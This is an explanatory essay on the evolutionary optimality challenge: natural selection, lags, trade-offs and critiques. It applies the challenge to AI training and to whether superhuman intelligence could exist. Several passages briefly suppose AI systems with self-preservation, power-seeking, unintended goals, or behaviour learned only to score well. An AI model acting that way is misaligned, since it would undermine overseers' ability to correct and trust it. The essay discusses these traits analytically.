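# The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge and Advanced AI

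## Natural selection, machine training and the traits in question

The evolutionary optimality challenge is a question about any supposedly better trait: if the trait would be so beneficial, why has natural selection not already produced it? Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, then at the University of Oxford, framed it in 2009 for proposals to enhance humans, and updated it with van der Merwe in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021).

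Suppose a company sells a pill that seems to improve long-term memory. It is odd that the body doesn't already make the chemical in it, since the body makes many others that act on the brain, and a good memory sounds as useful for gathering fruit as for revising for an exam. Perhaps there is a hidden drawback. Mice genetically engineered for better memory were also more sensitive to pain, which would probably have been a disadvantage in the wild. Bostrom and colleagues advise caution until someone can explain why the trait is missing. They accept three kinds of explanation: the trade-offs have changed, evolution could not produce the trait, or people value the trait even though it doesn't help them reproduce.

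Similar arguments appear in discussions of advanced AI. If minds far cleverer than ours are possible, why did none evolve? If every evolved animal tries to stay alive, will a machine do so too? Whether these arguments work depends on the details of natural selection and AI training.

### How natural selection works

In the 1970s, the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection: individuals in a population differ, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry discusses his formulations. Darwin used wolves as an example. A wolf with longer legs runs faster, catches more prey, is less likely to starve and leaves more pups, which inherit its long legs. After enough generations, the whole population has long legs. A variant spreads because it helps its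 bearers survive and reproduce now, whatever it might lead to later.

Fitness is an organism's expected contribution of its heritable traits to later generations. It is defined by expected rather than actual contribution because luck also affects which organisms reproduce. A strong, fast wolf that lightning kills before it breeds was still fit, just as a glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry, most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a disposition, partly because if "fittest" simply meant "having the most offspring", then "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition. The definition refers to later generations because counting only children can mislead. The philosopher Robert Brandon imagined one organism that always has two offspring and another that alternates between one and three.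 The averages are equal, yet after two generations the first line has four descendants and the second has three, and the gap keeps growing. Biologists use the term inclusive fitness when they also count the help an organism gives to its relatives, who share many of its genes.

A trait that raises fitness in one environment may lower it in another. A species' ancestral environment, or "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", is the set of conditions under which its traits were selected, including climate, predators, parasites and other members of the species. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the human ancestral environment lasted 200,000 years or more, mostly spent hunting and gathering, which excludes recent conditions such as office work.

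They came too late because selection is slow. Suppose a mutation raises fitness by 0.1 per cent, and one individual in 10,000 carries it. Each generation multiplies the odds of carrying it by about 1.001. For half the population to have it, the odds must rise from 1:9,999 to 1:1, which takes ln(9,999) ÷ ln(1.001), or roughly 9,200 generations. That is 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. A mutation with a larger advantage spreads faster, but Bostrom and colleagues cite reviews which found that selection on most traits in most species is fairly weak.

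Natural selection is limited by more than time. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over a landscape in which every location is a possible genotype (an organism's genetic make-up) and height is fitness. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces how biologists have interpreted this picture since. Selection moves a population uphill, usually one mutation at a time, until it reaches the top of whatever hill it was climbing and stops there. This peak is a local optimum, where any small change reduces fitness, although some larger set of changes might increase it.

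In an imaginary population of beetles, all have pale shells and a fitness of 1.00. A mutation for dark shells hides a beetle from birds and raises its fitness to 1.05, so it spreads until all the beetles are dark. Two more mutations could now occur. A heavier shell would protect against beaks but slow the beetle down, lowering its fitness to 1.02. Stronger legs would burn extra food and bring little benefit, lowering its fitness to 1.01. A beetle with both could carry its armour at full speed and would have a fitness of 1.20. But the population stays at 1.05, because a beetle with only one of the two mutations does worse than its neighbours, and its line tends to die out before the other mutation appears in it.

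*Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* attributes the valleys between peaks to this pattern, in which two mutations are harmful separately but beneficial together. The peak a population reaches depends on where it started and which mutations came first. A population can still cross a valley to another peak. If each mutation occurs in one birth in a million, both will occur in the same birth about once in a trillion, which may happen in a very large population. Chance fluctuations can also lower a small population's fitness for a while, and a change in the environment can change the landscape. *With a little help from my friends* describes how mild selection lets single mutants live long enough to acquire the other mutation, but then slows the spread of the beneficial pair.

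Real populations may get stuck in this way less often than the beetles suggest. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) reviews laboratory work on landscapes with many peaks, where the high peaks were still broadly accessible. A genotype can vary in thousands of directions, so a valley in two of them may have a way around it in a third. A claim that evolution got stuck therefore needs evidence in each case.

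### How developers make an AI model

A current AI model also develops through a great many small changes. It is a neural network, a very large collection of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training sets these strengths, which are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes two main stages of training, pretraining and post-training.

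In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the whole procedure for six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and then on another 1.9 trillion of more carefully chosen material. This stage gives a model most of its knowledge. People wrote a large part of the text, though no longer nearly all of it, since software generated about 10 trillion tokens of the K2 pretraining data. Either way, before anyone rewards the model for anything, it has been trained on many descriptions of people who fear death, want money or help strangers.

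The procedure that changes the weights is gradient descent. A formula, the loss, measures how bad the network's predictions were. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares the task to finding the lowest point of a landscape in total darkness with the help of a ball. Put the ball down, let it roll a little, stop it, let it roll a little more. Position stands for the weights and height for the loss, and each step applies one rule to every weight:

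new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

The slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, and the learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. Because the computer calculates the slope first, each step goes in a direction that should reduce the loss, whereas a mutation is undirected, and selection keeps or discards it afterwards. The ball can still get trapped because, as Hanada points out, it finds only a local minimum, which is the beetles' hill turned upside down. In practice, developers compute the slope from a few new examples at each step, so the landscape shifts slightly every time, and a hollow that holds the ball at one step may be gone by the next.

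Reinforcement learning is part of post-training. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and further gradient descent makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can reflect human preferences between answers or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. For the largest K2 model, the team trained five versions this way, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining where appropriate. They then merged the five sets of weights into one network, which took a few minutes, and finished by training it on worked demonstrations.

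The selection criterion is whatever a process of selection or training actually rewards. The term covers both fitness in the wild and the loss or score in training.

### Two differences

How closely training resembles evolution is disputed, but the two are at least mathematically related. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023) argues that gradient descent and a class of programs that imitate mutation and selection become equivalent in a limit. Two differences between training and evolution matter for almost any argument that draws conclusions about AI from biology.

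Gradient descent adjusts the finished network directly, whereas natural selection acts on the genome, which guides the growth of a brain that then spends a lifetime learning things no gene records. Evan Hubinger and colleagues refer to the "information funnel of DNA" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). According to Bostrom and colleagues, selection can write only a few bits into the genome per generation. Training can revise all of the roughly 379 billion weights in the largest K2 model at every step. Joe Carlsmith suggests in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that a closer analogy to machine learning would be evolution selecting among entire human brains, including the concepts needed to think about goals such as spreading one's genes. Even so, developers cannot directly specify a network's goal. The gradient shows which change in the weights would improve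 the score, but many different goals inside the network might produce the same improvement.

The other difference is that developers choose what to reward, whereas nobody chose fitness as the criterion for natural selection. In this respect, training is more like the selective breeding of dogs, pigeons and cattle, which Darwin used to explain natural selection. A laboratory can reward a model for admitting that it does not know something, and can change the reward next month if it dislikes the result. But if the checking program passes wrong answers that look right, training also rewards answers of that sort, even if the developers did not intend it.

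### The traits, and three questions about them

People who write about advanced AI disagree over which traits it will have. Five come up again and again:

- Intelligence above the human level, across most kinds of work and not just in chess or arithmetic.
- Coherent pursuit of goals, so that the system's choices fit one stable set of aims. Human choices often don't.
- Goals of its own, meaning goals that its developers did not intend.
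- Self-preservation and power-seeking: efforts to stay in operation and to acquire money, computing power or influence, whether for their own sake or as a means to something else. These lie behind many fears of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it.
- Kindness towards people, or the absence of it.

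Two of these traits appear in the original discussion of human enhancement. Bostrom and colleagues list intelligence among the traits that may be good for the person who has them, and compassion among those that may be good for society.

Arguments about the five traits tend to conflate three questions: what natural selection could produce, what it would have favoured in the ancestral environment, and what training will produce. For example, no animal is more intelligent than humans. This may be because natural selection could not produce one, or because the benefits of extra intelligence would not have outweighed the need for more food. Neither explanation settles whether engineers can build a more intelligent machine.

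The biological facts about self-preservation are hardly in doubt. Natural selection could produce a fear of death, and strongly favoured it in creatures that had to stay alive to breed. A model's score in training need not depend on its own survival in that way. The model might still learn something like this fear from human writing, or work out that it cannot finish a task once somebody has switched it off, but those claims need evidence about training.

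Kindness is harder to classify. Humans are kind within limits that suited their ancestors' reproduction, and a developer can reward a model for being kind well beyond those limits. But the developer can only score behaviour, and a model might behave kindly because it cares about people or because it has learned what scores well.

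## The evolutionary optimality challenge and its three answers

### From a law to a question

An early version of the challenge was a warning to people who hoped to raise human intelligence with surgery or drugs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, wrote in *Algernon's Law* (1996, revised 1999) that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The law is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, a mouse that becomes brilliant after an operation and then loses everything it gained.

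Mutations occur constantly. If a single one could make people much cleverer without harmful side effects, somebody would probably have been born with it long ago, and it would have spread to everyone because its carriers had more children. That has not happened, so any mutation with such a large effect must have had side effects that outweighed the benefit. The argument applies only to improvements that are both simple and major. A minor improvement might still be spreading, and a complicated one might need a dozen mutations that never occurred in the same person.

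Yudkowsky thought enhancement was still possible under the law, which "can be outwitted, but it can't be outwitted by accident." He imagined people with extra neurons for one ability and fewer for the rest. In a tribe, being the best at chess would not have made up for being worse at avoiding predators, but a modern society could use such people.

Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, replaced the law with a question and widened it from intelligence to any trait: "If the proposed intervention would result in an enhancement ..." Bostrom and colleagues kept this wording in the 2021 update, except that "an enhancement" became "a beneficial enhancement". The extra word matters because both chapters define an enhancement as something that improves some part of a person beyond the normal healthy range, or adds a new capacity such as a magnetic sense, whether or not anyone is better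 off. A drug that made people sweat more than any healthy person does would count as an enhancement, but we don't need a theory to explain why humans did not evolve to sweat more than is useful.

Under Yudkowsky's law, every big and simple enhancement has a cost. The question leaves room for a good answer, and most of both chapters is about which answers are good. Bostrom and Sandberg compare evolution to a superb engineer, then look for the places where the comparison fails, because a much worse engineer might still improve on the work there. Someone who could never design a car can fit one with tyres for icy roads, which is an altered trade-off. Someone with a tool that the designer lacked may manage a repair that the designer could not, which corresponds to evolutionary incapacity. And a mediocre mechanic can turn a BMW into a container for rainwater, which is an improvement for anybody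 who wants rainwater. That is value discordance. (In 2009 the names for the other two answers were "changed tradeoffs" and "evolutionary restrictions".)

Much of the interest in these ideas has come from people who take, sell or study drugs for the brain. In *The Algernon Argument* (2010), the essayist Gwern Branwen cited Yudkowsky's law as a reason to doubt most supplements that promise greater intelligence. Gwern's reading list, the *'Algernon's Law' directory*, covers the energy cost of growing a brain, the competition between brain and gut, and the working memory of young chimpanzees.

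The psychologists Hertwig and Hills (2017) also approach such drugs through evolution in *The evolutionary limits to neuroenhancement*. More of a mental ability is not always better, even for the task it serves. Someone doing a crossword will solve very little if they give up on each clue at once or never move on to another. A drug that lengthens attention should therefore help the easily distracted and hinder the stubborn. Stimulants and modafinil, a drug for staying awake, do tend to help people who perform poorly without them, while strong performers often gain little or get worse. Improving one ability can also impair another, as when a large dose of coffee makes people alert but anxious, with unsteady hands.

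### Altered trade-offs

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of a person's body mass but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. In a newborn, it uses 60 per cent. On a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day, an adult's brain uses about 400, so a brain that used a tenth more would need another 40, which is less than half a banana. Few people in a rich country would notice the difference. But a forager had to find that extra food every day, even in a bad season with children to feed, and the extra thinking had to bring enough benefit to make up for it.

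On this account, selection stopped enlarging the brain at the point where further growth would have lowered fitness overall, and cheap food has since moved that point. Bostrom and colleagues mention the relatively small brains of bats that hunt in uncluttered places, where flying takes a lot of food and catching prey takes little thought. Birth set another limit, since a baby's head has to fit through a pelvis that must also work for walking upright. Caesarean sections have loosened that limit. A treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy would therefore meet the challenge well, but it might not achieve much. The correlation between brain size and cognitive capacity is about 0.4, so size accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in ability.

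Bostrom and Sandberg also discuss the placebo effect in the original chapter. Some patients recover faster because they believe they are being treated, which raises the question of why the body doesn't always heal that fast. One explanation is that healing takes a lot of energy. A fever raises a person's metabolic rate by about 13 per cent for every degree, and a body that uses up its reserves on recovery has less left for the next infection or a month when food is scarce. It may be safer to hold back until there are signs of safety, such as regular meals and somebody to look after you. If that is right, people who are safe and well fed might benefit from a treatment that triggers the full response, although a more active immune system could also attack the body's own tissues.

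People now have new resources, such as food, safety and medicine, but they also face new demands. Hunter-gatherers seem to have had little need to count beyond five or ten. A forager who concentrated on one object for hours might have missed a leopard, but an accountant needs that kind of concentration to find errors in a spreadsheet. Drugs such as methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, shift the balance towards concentration.

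Sleep saves energy, but it also has other functions that biologists understand poorly. If people slept as long as they do only to save energy, those with plenty of food would no longer need to, and modafinil would be an easy improvement. But if the other functions are the reason, plentiful food changes nothing. To use this answer, somebody has to know what was traded against what, and which side has changed.

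### Evolutionary incapacity

Bostrom and colleagues divide evolutionary incapacity into fundamental inability, local optima and lags, and admit that the three overlap.

Fundamental inability explains why no animal has diamond teeth. Genes code for proteins, which work in water using weak chemical forces. Bostrom and Sandberg cite an estimate that adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about twenty times the energy provided by the reaction that powers most enzymes. For similar reasons, evolution cannot produce titanium skeletons, silicon chips, or the artificial red blood cells in one theoretical design, which would let people hold their breath for 3.8 hours.

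Evolution must have been unable to produce the trait at all, not just unable to produce it in one particular way. It could not have made a thigh bone out of titanium, but it could have made bones thicker. Anyone who wants unbreakable legs must still explain why thicker bones did not evolve, perhaps because of the weight. *What is Algernon's Law?*, an essay critical of the law, gives iodised salt as an example of an improvement that evolution could not have made. No gene can produce iodine, because it is an element, but a gene might help the body manage on less of it, so we must also check whether evolution could have provided the same benefit that way.

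The imaginary beetles with dark shells were stuck at a local optimum, and the human appendix may be a real example. It has some immune function, but it easily becomes infected, and before surgery and antibiotics appendicitis threatened the lives of fairly young people. Humans without an appendix might well have left more descendants. Yet a small appendix is more likely to become infected than a large one, so each step towards losing the organ would have increased the risk until it was gone entirely. A surgeon can avoid this problem by removing the whole organ at once. Bostrom and colleagues put this forward only as a plausible story, and it would fail if the benefit of the immune function turned out to outweigh the harm from infections.

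Inheritance can also keep evolution from reaching the best outcome, as in sickle-cell disease. People carry two copies of most genes. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, but two cause a potentially fatal anaemia. Where malaria is common, it would be best for everybody to have exactly one copy of the variant, but a population can't stay that way because each parent passes on one of their two copies of the gene at random. If every adult had one copy of the variant, about a quarter of their children would have two and a quarter would have none.

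Selection can at best hold the variant at an intermediate frequency. If malaria lowers the fitness of people without the variant by 15 per cent, and everyone with two copies dies before having children, the variant settles at 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 1), or 13 per cent of all copies of the gene. About 23 per cent of babies then have the protective single copy and 1.7 per cent have the disease. Embryo screening could give every child exactly one copy.

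A still better variant, haemoglobin C, protects people with two copies against malaria without causing the anaemia. But people with one copy of it and one of either common variant are worse off, and while haemoglobin C is rare, nearly everyone who has it has only one copy. So it stays rare because of a valley like the beetles', but within a single gene.

A gene may also have one good effect and one bad one. A variant called ε4 makes diarrhoea less common in childhood but raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease in middle age. Selection can favour such a gene despite its bad effect, but a future treatment might leave it active in children and silence it in adults. Over long periods, other genes usually evolve to suppress the bad effect, so it is often temporary.

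Peahens prefer peacocks with extravagant tails, which only healthy males can grow. The species would probably do better if every male had a modest tail, but a male who grew one by himself would save energy but find no mate, so extravagant tails persist.

A lag occurs when selection favours a trait that has not yet had time to spread. Humans typically lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after infancy. Dairy farming made this ability useful in adults, and selection has favoured people who keep it over the past 5,000 to 10,000 years. About 35 per cent of adults can now digest lactose. Pills containing the missing enzyme, lactase, give the others much the same benefit, and the challenge provides no reason to distrust them.

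### How long a lag lasts

The 9,200 generations worked out earlier, for a mutation with an advantage of 0.1 per cent, come from both chapters. The general formula for the time a mutation takes to go from a share p₀ of all copies of a gene to a share p₁ is:

t = (1/s) × ln[p₁(1 − p₀) ÷ (p₀(1 − p₁))]

Here s is the advantage. The earlier figure comes from s = 0.001, p₀ = 0.0001 and p₁ = 0.5, which make the logarithm 9.21. An advantage of 10 per cent reduces that figure to 92 generations, as Bostrom and Sandberg also state.

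Both chapters, however, describe the mutation as recessive, which means that only people with two copies benefit. The formula does not fit that description. It assumes that each copy adds 0.1 per cent, so a person with a single copy already has an advantage. A recessive mutation has to meet another copy of itself before it does anything. If it makes up 0.01 per cent of the copies in a well-mixed population, this happens in one birth in 100 million (0.0001 × 0.0001), so selection has almost nothing to act on. The correct formula for a recessive mutation has two more terms:

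t = (1/s) × {1/p₀ − 1/p₁ + ln[p₁(1 − p₀) ÷ (p₀(1 − p₁))]}

With the same numbers, this is 1,000 × (10,000 − 2 + 9.21), or about ten million generations. At 25 years per generation, that is 250 million years, roughly as long as mammals have existed.

The percentages may refer to people who show the trait instead of copies of the gene. The mutation would then rise from 1 to 71 per cent of copies, which takes about 104,000 generations, or 2.6 million years. Under either reading, 9,200 generations is wrong for a recessive mutation but right for one where each copy helps.

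The slip does little harm to the chapters' argument, because a lag is a good answer to the challenge when it is long, and for recessive traits it is much longer than stated. In practice, whether such a rare recessive mutation spread would depend on luck. Among a few million people, probably nobody would have two copies unless relatives had children together, though in a very small population the mutation might become common by chance.

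The calculation also leaves out the period when a mutation is most likely to be lost. At first only one person carries it, and that person may die young for an unrelated reason. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an online essay, gives a standard approximation in which the probability that a beneficial mutation eventually spreads to the whole population is twice its advantage. For an advantage of 0.1 per cent, that is one chance in 500. The essay also estimates that in a population of a million, a particular mutation may turn up only once in a hundred generations. Together these figures imply an average wait of about 50,000 generations for a copy that goes on to spread, more than five times as long as it then takes to reach half the population.

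The lag is much shorter when the advantage is larger. Over ten thousand years, or about 400 generations, an advantage of 0.1 per cent would multiply the odds of carrying a mutation by only 1.5. The ability to digest milk went from rare to common in that time, so its advantage must have been far larger, probably a few per cent.

### Value discordance

Humans did not evolve a reproductive off-switch that they could control at will, since people who used it would have left fewer descendants. Many people want one anyway, and contraception provides it. Bostrom and colleagues add that in the long run selection could favour people who dislike contraceptives or want as many children as possible.

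Happiness is a less tidy example than contraception, where the loss of fitness is exactly what the user wants. People soon get used to good fortune, such as a pay rise, which presumably stopped our ancestors from becoming complacent. Jealousy, anxiety and envy of other people's status may also have helped them survive and reproduce. A treatment that raised people's usual mood, or weakened some of these emotions, would therefore meet the challenge, because it would have lowered fitness and people value happiness for other reasons. But someone who feels less anxiety might also drive more carelessly, which is bad by their own standards as well as for their fitness.

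Bostrom and colleagues require more for this answer than the observation that people care about things other than reproduction, because the answer would be easy to abuse if that were enough. If neither of the other answers fits the memory pill, it probably has some effect that reduces fitness, and its supporters have to identify a plausible one and judge that it is worth accepting. If they have no idea what the effect is, it could be a serious illness that appears years later.

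Many traits that increase fitness are also traits people want. Good eyesight, for example, helped people survive, so value discordance cannot explain why eyesight is no better than it is. When a desirable trait does not increase fitness, it may benefit the person who has it or other people. Greater compassion might have left a person with fewer descendants while making life better for the neighbours.

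### What to do with the answer

Bostrom and colleagues describe four positions in which someone who has asked the question may end up.

We are worst informed when we have no plausible idea why the trait is missing. They advise great caution in this case, and attention to subtle side effects, but they call this a weak recommendation that other evidence can outweigh. A long history of successful use, or good results in animals with similar biology, might be enough.

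A plausible explanation may instead count against the treatment. If conditions have not changed in any way that matters, if evolution could have produced the trait by now, and if people want from it just what selection rewarded, there is strong reason to expect the treatment to fail or backfire.

There may be several plausible explanations that cannot all be true. It is encouraging if the treatment looks good under all of them. If it looks good under only some, the user has to weigh its expected value. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a drug's only drawback is burning more calories, making it worth 10 points to the user, and a 30 per cent chance that it slowly damages memory, making it worth minus 40. The expected value is 7 − 12 = −5, so the user should avoid the drug or wait for a study that can distinguish between the two explanations.

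The most favourable position is to have a convincing account of why humans would lack the trait even if it were good for them. Bostrom and colleagues call this a green light, though it removes only one reason for pessimism. Bostrom and Sandberg treat every enhancement as an intervention paired with the trait it is meant to produce. Evolutionary history is mostly evidence about the trait, so clinical trials are still needed to find out, for example, whether a particular pill damages the liver.

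### Does the challenge assume too much of evolution?

The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan (2011), in *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, think people who appeal to nature's wisdom give natural selection far too much credit. They favour deliberate genetic modification, which they expect to overcome many of the obstacles to human well-being that unaided evolution creates. *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing* credits them with a list of a dozen deficiencies in the evolutionary process.

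Powell and Buchanan object to cautionary rules based on evolutionary history for two reasons. They argue that these rules rest on a "strong adaptationist" view, roughly that selection has shaped most traits for some function and brought them close to the best possible form. They also argue that the rules depend on what a trait was selected for, which is indirect and possibly misleading evidence about what will happen if somebody changes it now. They would rather study cause and effect in how an organism develops.

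Bostrom and colleagues reply that they never assumed evolution was optimal, since all three answers describe ways it falls short of what people want. They add that anyone who overrates evolution will raise too many false alarms. If even such a person approves a treatment, that should increase confidence in it.

This is a fair reply to the charge of adaptationism, although false alarms also do harm, because people go without treatments that would have helped them. It does less to answer the complaint about function, because a mistaken belief about what a trait was for can make a harmful change look safe just as easily as it can make a helpful one look dangerous. For example, anyone convinced that sleep exists only to save energy would conclude that modern people can safely do without much of it. Bostrom and colleagues concede part of this when they write that nobody would need the challenge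 if biologists fully understood the mechanisms. Until then, they want it used alongside trials and laboratory work. Powell and Buchanan, in a later version of their argument, find a "kernel of truth" in appeals to the wisdom of nature and call for suitable cautionary rules, so the remaining disagreement is largely about what evidence those rules should use.

### Putting the challenge to a machine

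When the proposal is a pill, the challenge is mainly a warning about side effects. Selection has adjusted the parts of the body to one another, so changing one can upset the rest, as in the mice that gained better memories and felt more pain. That warning does not apply to a computer built to have a better memory than any human's, because there is no evolved body to disturb. Bostrom and colleagues do expect complications when engineered parts have to work with living tissue, but those arise from putting the parts inside a person.

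Changing a trained neural network can also have side-effects, because training has adjusted its weights to one another. Anyone trying to predict them should look at how developers trained the network rather than at the history of human evolution, which is little help.

If no evolved creature has a trait, what an engineer can conclude depends on why the trait is missing. Birds cannot carry 300 passengers because of limits on muscle, bone and food that do not apply to a jet engine. Similarly, if a trait is missing because it needed too many calories or a wider pelvis, or because proteins cannot build it, its absence is evidence only about animals. If it is missing because good designs are so rare that any search method would have difficulty finding them, engineers may have difficulty too. If the trait lowered fitness, its absence is no evidence that it is hard to build, because selection would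 have removed it however easily it arose.

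## If greater intelligence is possible, why did it not evolve?

As far as anyone knows, humans are the most intelligent animals that have ever lived. Some people treat this as evidence about machines. If a much better mind were possible, they reason, evolution would have found it by now, and engineers are unlikely to succeed where evolution failed. Sceptics rarely write the argument out in full, but it has to run roughly like this:

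1. If minds much more capable than ours were possible, natural selection would have produced one.
2. It has not.
3. So such minds are impossible, or each improvement costs more than it brings in.
4. Whatever limits evolved minds also limits machines.
5. So machines will not become much more capable than we are.

Line 2 is true on Earth, and line 3 follows from the first two. The remaining claims to defend are that selection would have produced a better mind if one were possible, and that the limits on evolved minds also apply to machines. A law that held for every possible mind, whatever it was made of, would support line 4 directly. Several writers who doubt superhuman AI think they have found such a law about trade-offs.

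### The case for a ceiling

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that trade-offs apply to everything "made or born". A Swiss army knife does many jobs passably but none very well, and he expects the same of a mind that tries to do everything. He sees intelligence as many separate abilities. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is much less intelligent than we are in other ways. Kelly therefore expects AI to bring hundreds of new kinds of mind that beat us at particular things, but no single one that beats us at everything. He also questions the assumption that the limit of intelligence lies far above us, asking, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He gives no evidence that we are, and he ends by admitting he could be wrong.

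*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a 2017 reply on Princeton University's CITP Blog, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that this rules out superintelligence. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting, yet every professional centre fielder is better than the post's author at all of them. Machines could likewise overtake people in one ability after another, with no single moment when they became "smarter".

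The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in a 2017 essay now on *The Intrinsic Perspective*, argues from trade-offs in evolution that superintelligence is impossible. He asks readers to imagine an organism that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, divide faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He says nobody could build such an organism, because a change that improves it in one environment will usually make it worse in others. Hoel thinks the same holds for minds. Training a network for one task handicaps it for another, and any generalist will lose to specialists that give up some abilities to maximise the rest. He calls this a "No Free Lunch principle".

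John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, reached a similar conclusion by studying human minds. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) argues that any program that makes its owner clever about one thing makes the owner stupid about others. Evolution got around this by combining many narrow programs, such as those for faces, contagion and the movement of objects, each useless outside its own field. These programs need managing, as Tooby found when he was halfway up a cliff and fear of falling interfered with climbing to safety. But he does not think that humans are near a limit. He argues that evolution tried only a tiny fraction of possible programs, and he expects engineers to find many more and connect them. His law counts against a single master algorithm, but a machine could still outperform us by having more and better programs.

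James Miles (2024) argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that group life limits intelligence. Cleverer animals are better at cheating one another, so they live in smaller groups, where there are fewer chances to cheat. Wildebeest gather in tens of thousands, while baboons live in groups of up to a couple of hundred and chimpanzees rarely in groups of more than a hundred. Since advanced language, writing and scholarship need large groups that divide up the work, intelligence normally stops rising at the level of a clever ape. Humans got past that point in what the biologist John Maynard Smith counted as one of eight major transitions in the history of life. Miles thinks we then reached a second limit. Once shared ideas, rather than family ties, hold a society together, natural selection can no longer act, and people stop getting cleverer. He infers that intelligent aliens would also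 have an average IQ of around 100.

That number means little, because psychologists set the average IQ of whatever reference population they use to 100. The second ceiling is doubtful too. Selection continues as long as people with different genes have different numbers of children, and the ability to digest milk spread among farmers long after culture began. Perhaps cleverer people no longer have more children than others, but that depends on the society and could change. In any case, Miles's claim covers only minds that evolve naturally. He treats AI separately, and worries that it may lack compassion.

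### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Hoel's principle is named after a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. He does not base his argument on the mathematics, since he knows that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, however unlikely. Goldfeder, Wyder, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues rely on it more heavily in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), citing it to argue that a truly general AI is not feasible.

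The theorem is about searching for good inputs to an unknown function. Let X be a finite set of inputs, Y a finite set of scores, and F the set of all functions from X to Y. A search algorithm tries an input, sees its score, uses what it has seen so far to choose the next input, and never tries the same one twice. Write S(f, m, A) for the list of scores that algorithm A has collected after m tries on the function f. A performance measure c turns this list into one number, such as the best score so far. In the form that Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give, any two algorithms A and B satisfy

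number of f in F with c(S(f, m, A)) = k  equals  number of f in F with c(S(f, m, B)) = k

for every measure c, every result k and every m up to the size of X. So if all functions are equally likely, no algorithm does better on average than any other, and a careful search does no better than picking inputs at random.

The smallest interesting case has two inputs, a and b, and two scores, 0 and 1. This gives four possible functions, and the searcher wants to find a 1 on the first try.

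| f(a) | f(b) | Trying a first | Trying b first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | fails | fails |
| 0 | 1 | fails | succeeds |
| 1 | 0 | succeeds | fails |
| 1 | 1 | succeeds | succeeds |

Each strategy succeeds on two of the four functions. Now suppose we learn that f(a) is always at least as large as f(b), which rules out the second row. Trying a first succeeds on two of the remaining three functions and trying b first succeeds on only one, so a single fact about which functions can occur has made trying a first the better strategy.

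Igel and Toussaint also explain a sharper version of the theorem, which gives the exact condition for a tie. If the functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms tie on them if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the inputs of any function in the set always produces a function in the set. The three remaining functions fail this test, because swapping a and b in the third row produces the second row, which we removed. Their formula for the number of non-empty sets that pass gives 7 of 15 for two inputs and two scores, and 31 of 65,535 for four inputs and two scores.

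A set chosen at random therefore almost never meets the condition. Real problems are also likely to fail it because neighbouring points tend to have similar values, just as two points a metre apart on a hillside usually have similar heights. Shuffling all the points would put peaks next to valley floors, and the result would not be a hillside. Igel and Toussaint prove that any real limit on steepness between neighbouring points is enough to violate the condition.

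Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that nobody should read the theorem as a claim that all problems are equally likely. He used that assumption as a tool for comparing algorithms. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it meets. But he adds that we cannot justify a favourite algorithm just by pointing out that real problems are not equally likely, because we also have to show that the more likely problems are ones that suit it.

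One type of neural network can apparently do well in many unrelated fields because the fields share simple regularities. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) offer evidence for this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measure the simplicity of a dataset by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Nearly all possible datasets have no program much shorter than the data, and so no pattern to learn, but the real datasets they examined were far simpler. They also rearranged tables about subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks built for recognising pictures. The networks learned the patterns well enough for the team to prove limits on their errors with new data. Even untrained language models with random weights favoured simple sequences over complicated ones.

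This does not refute the theorem, and a sceptic can still ask how we know that future problems will resemble past ones. But this is the philosophical problem of induction, which human minds face too.

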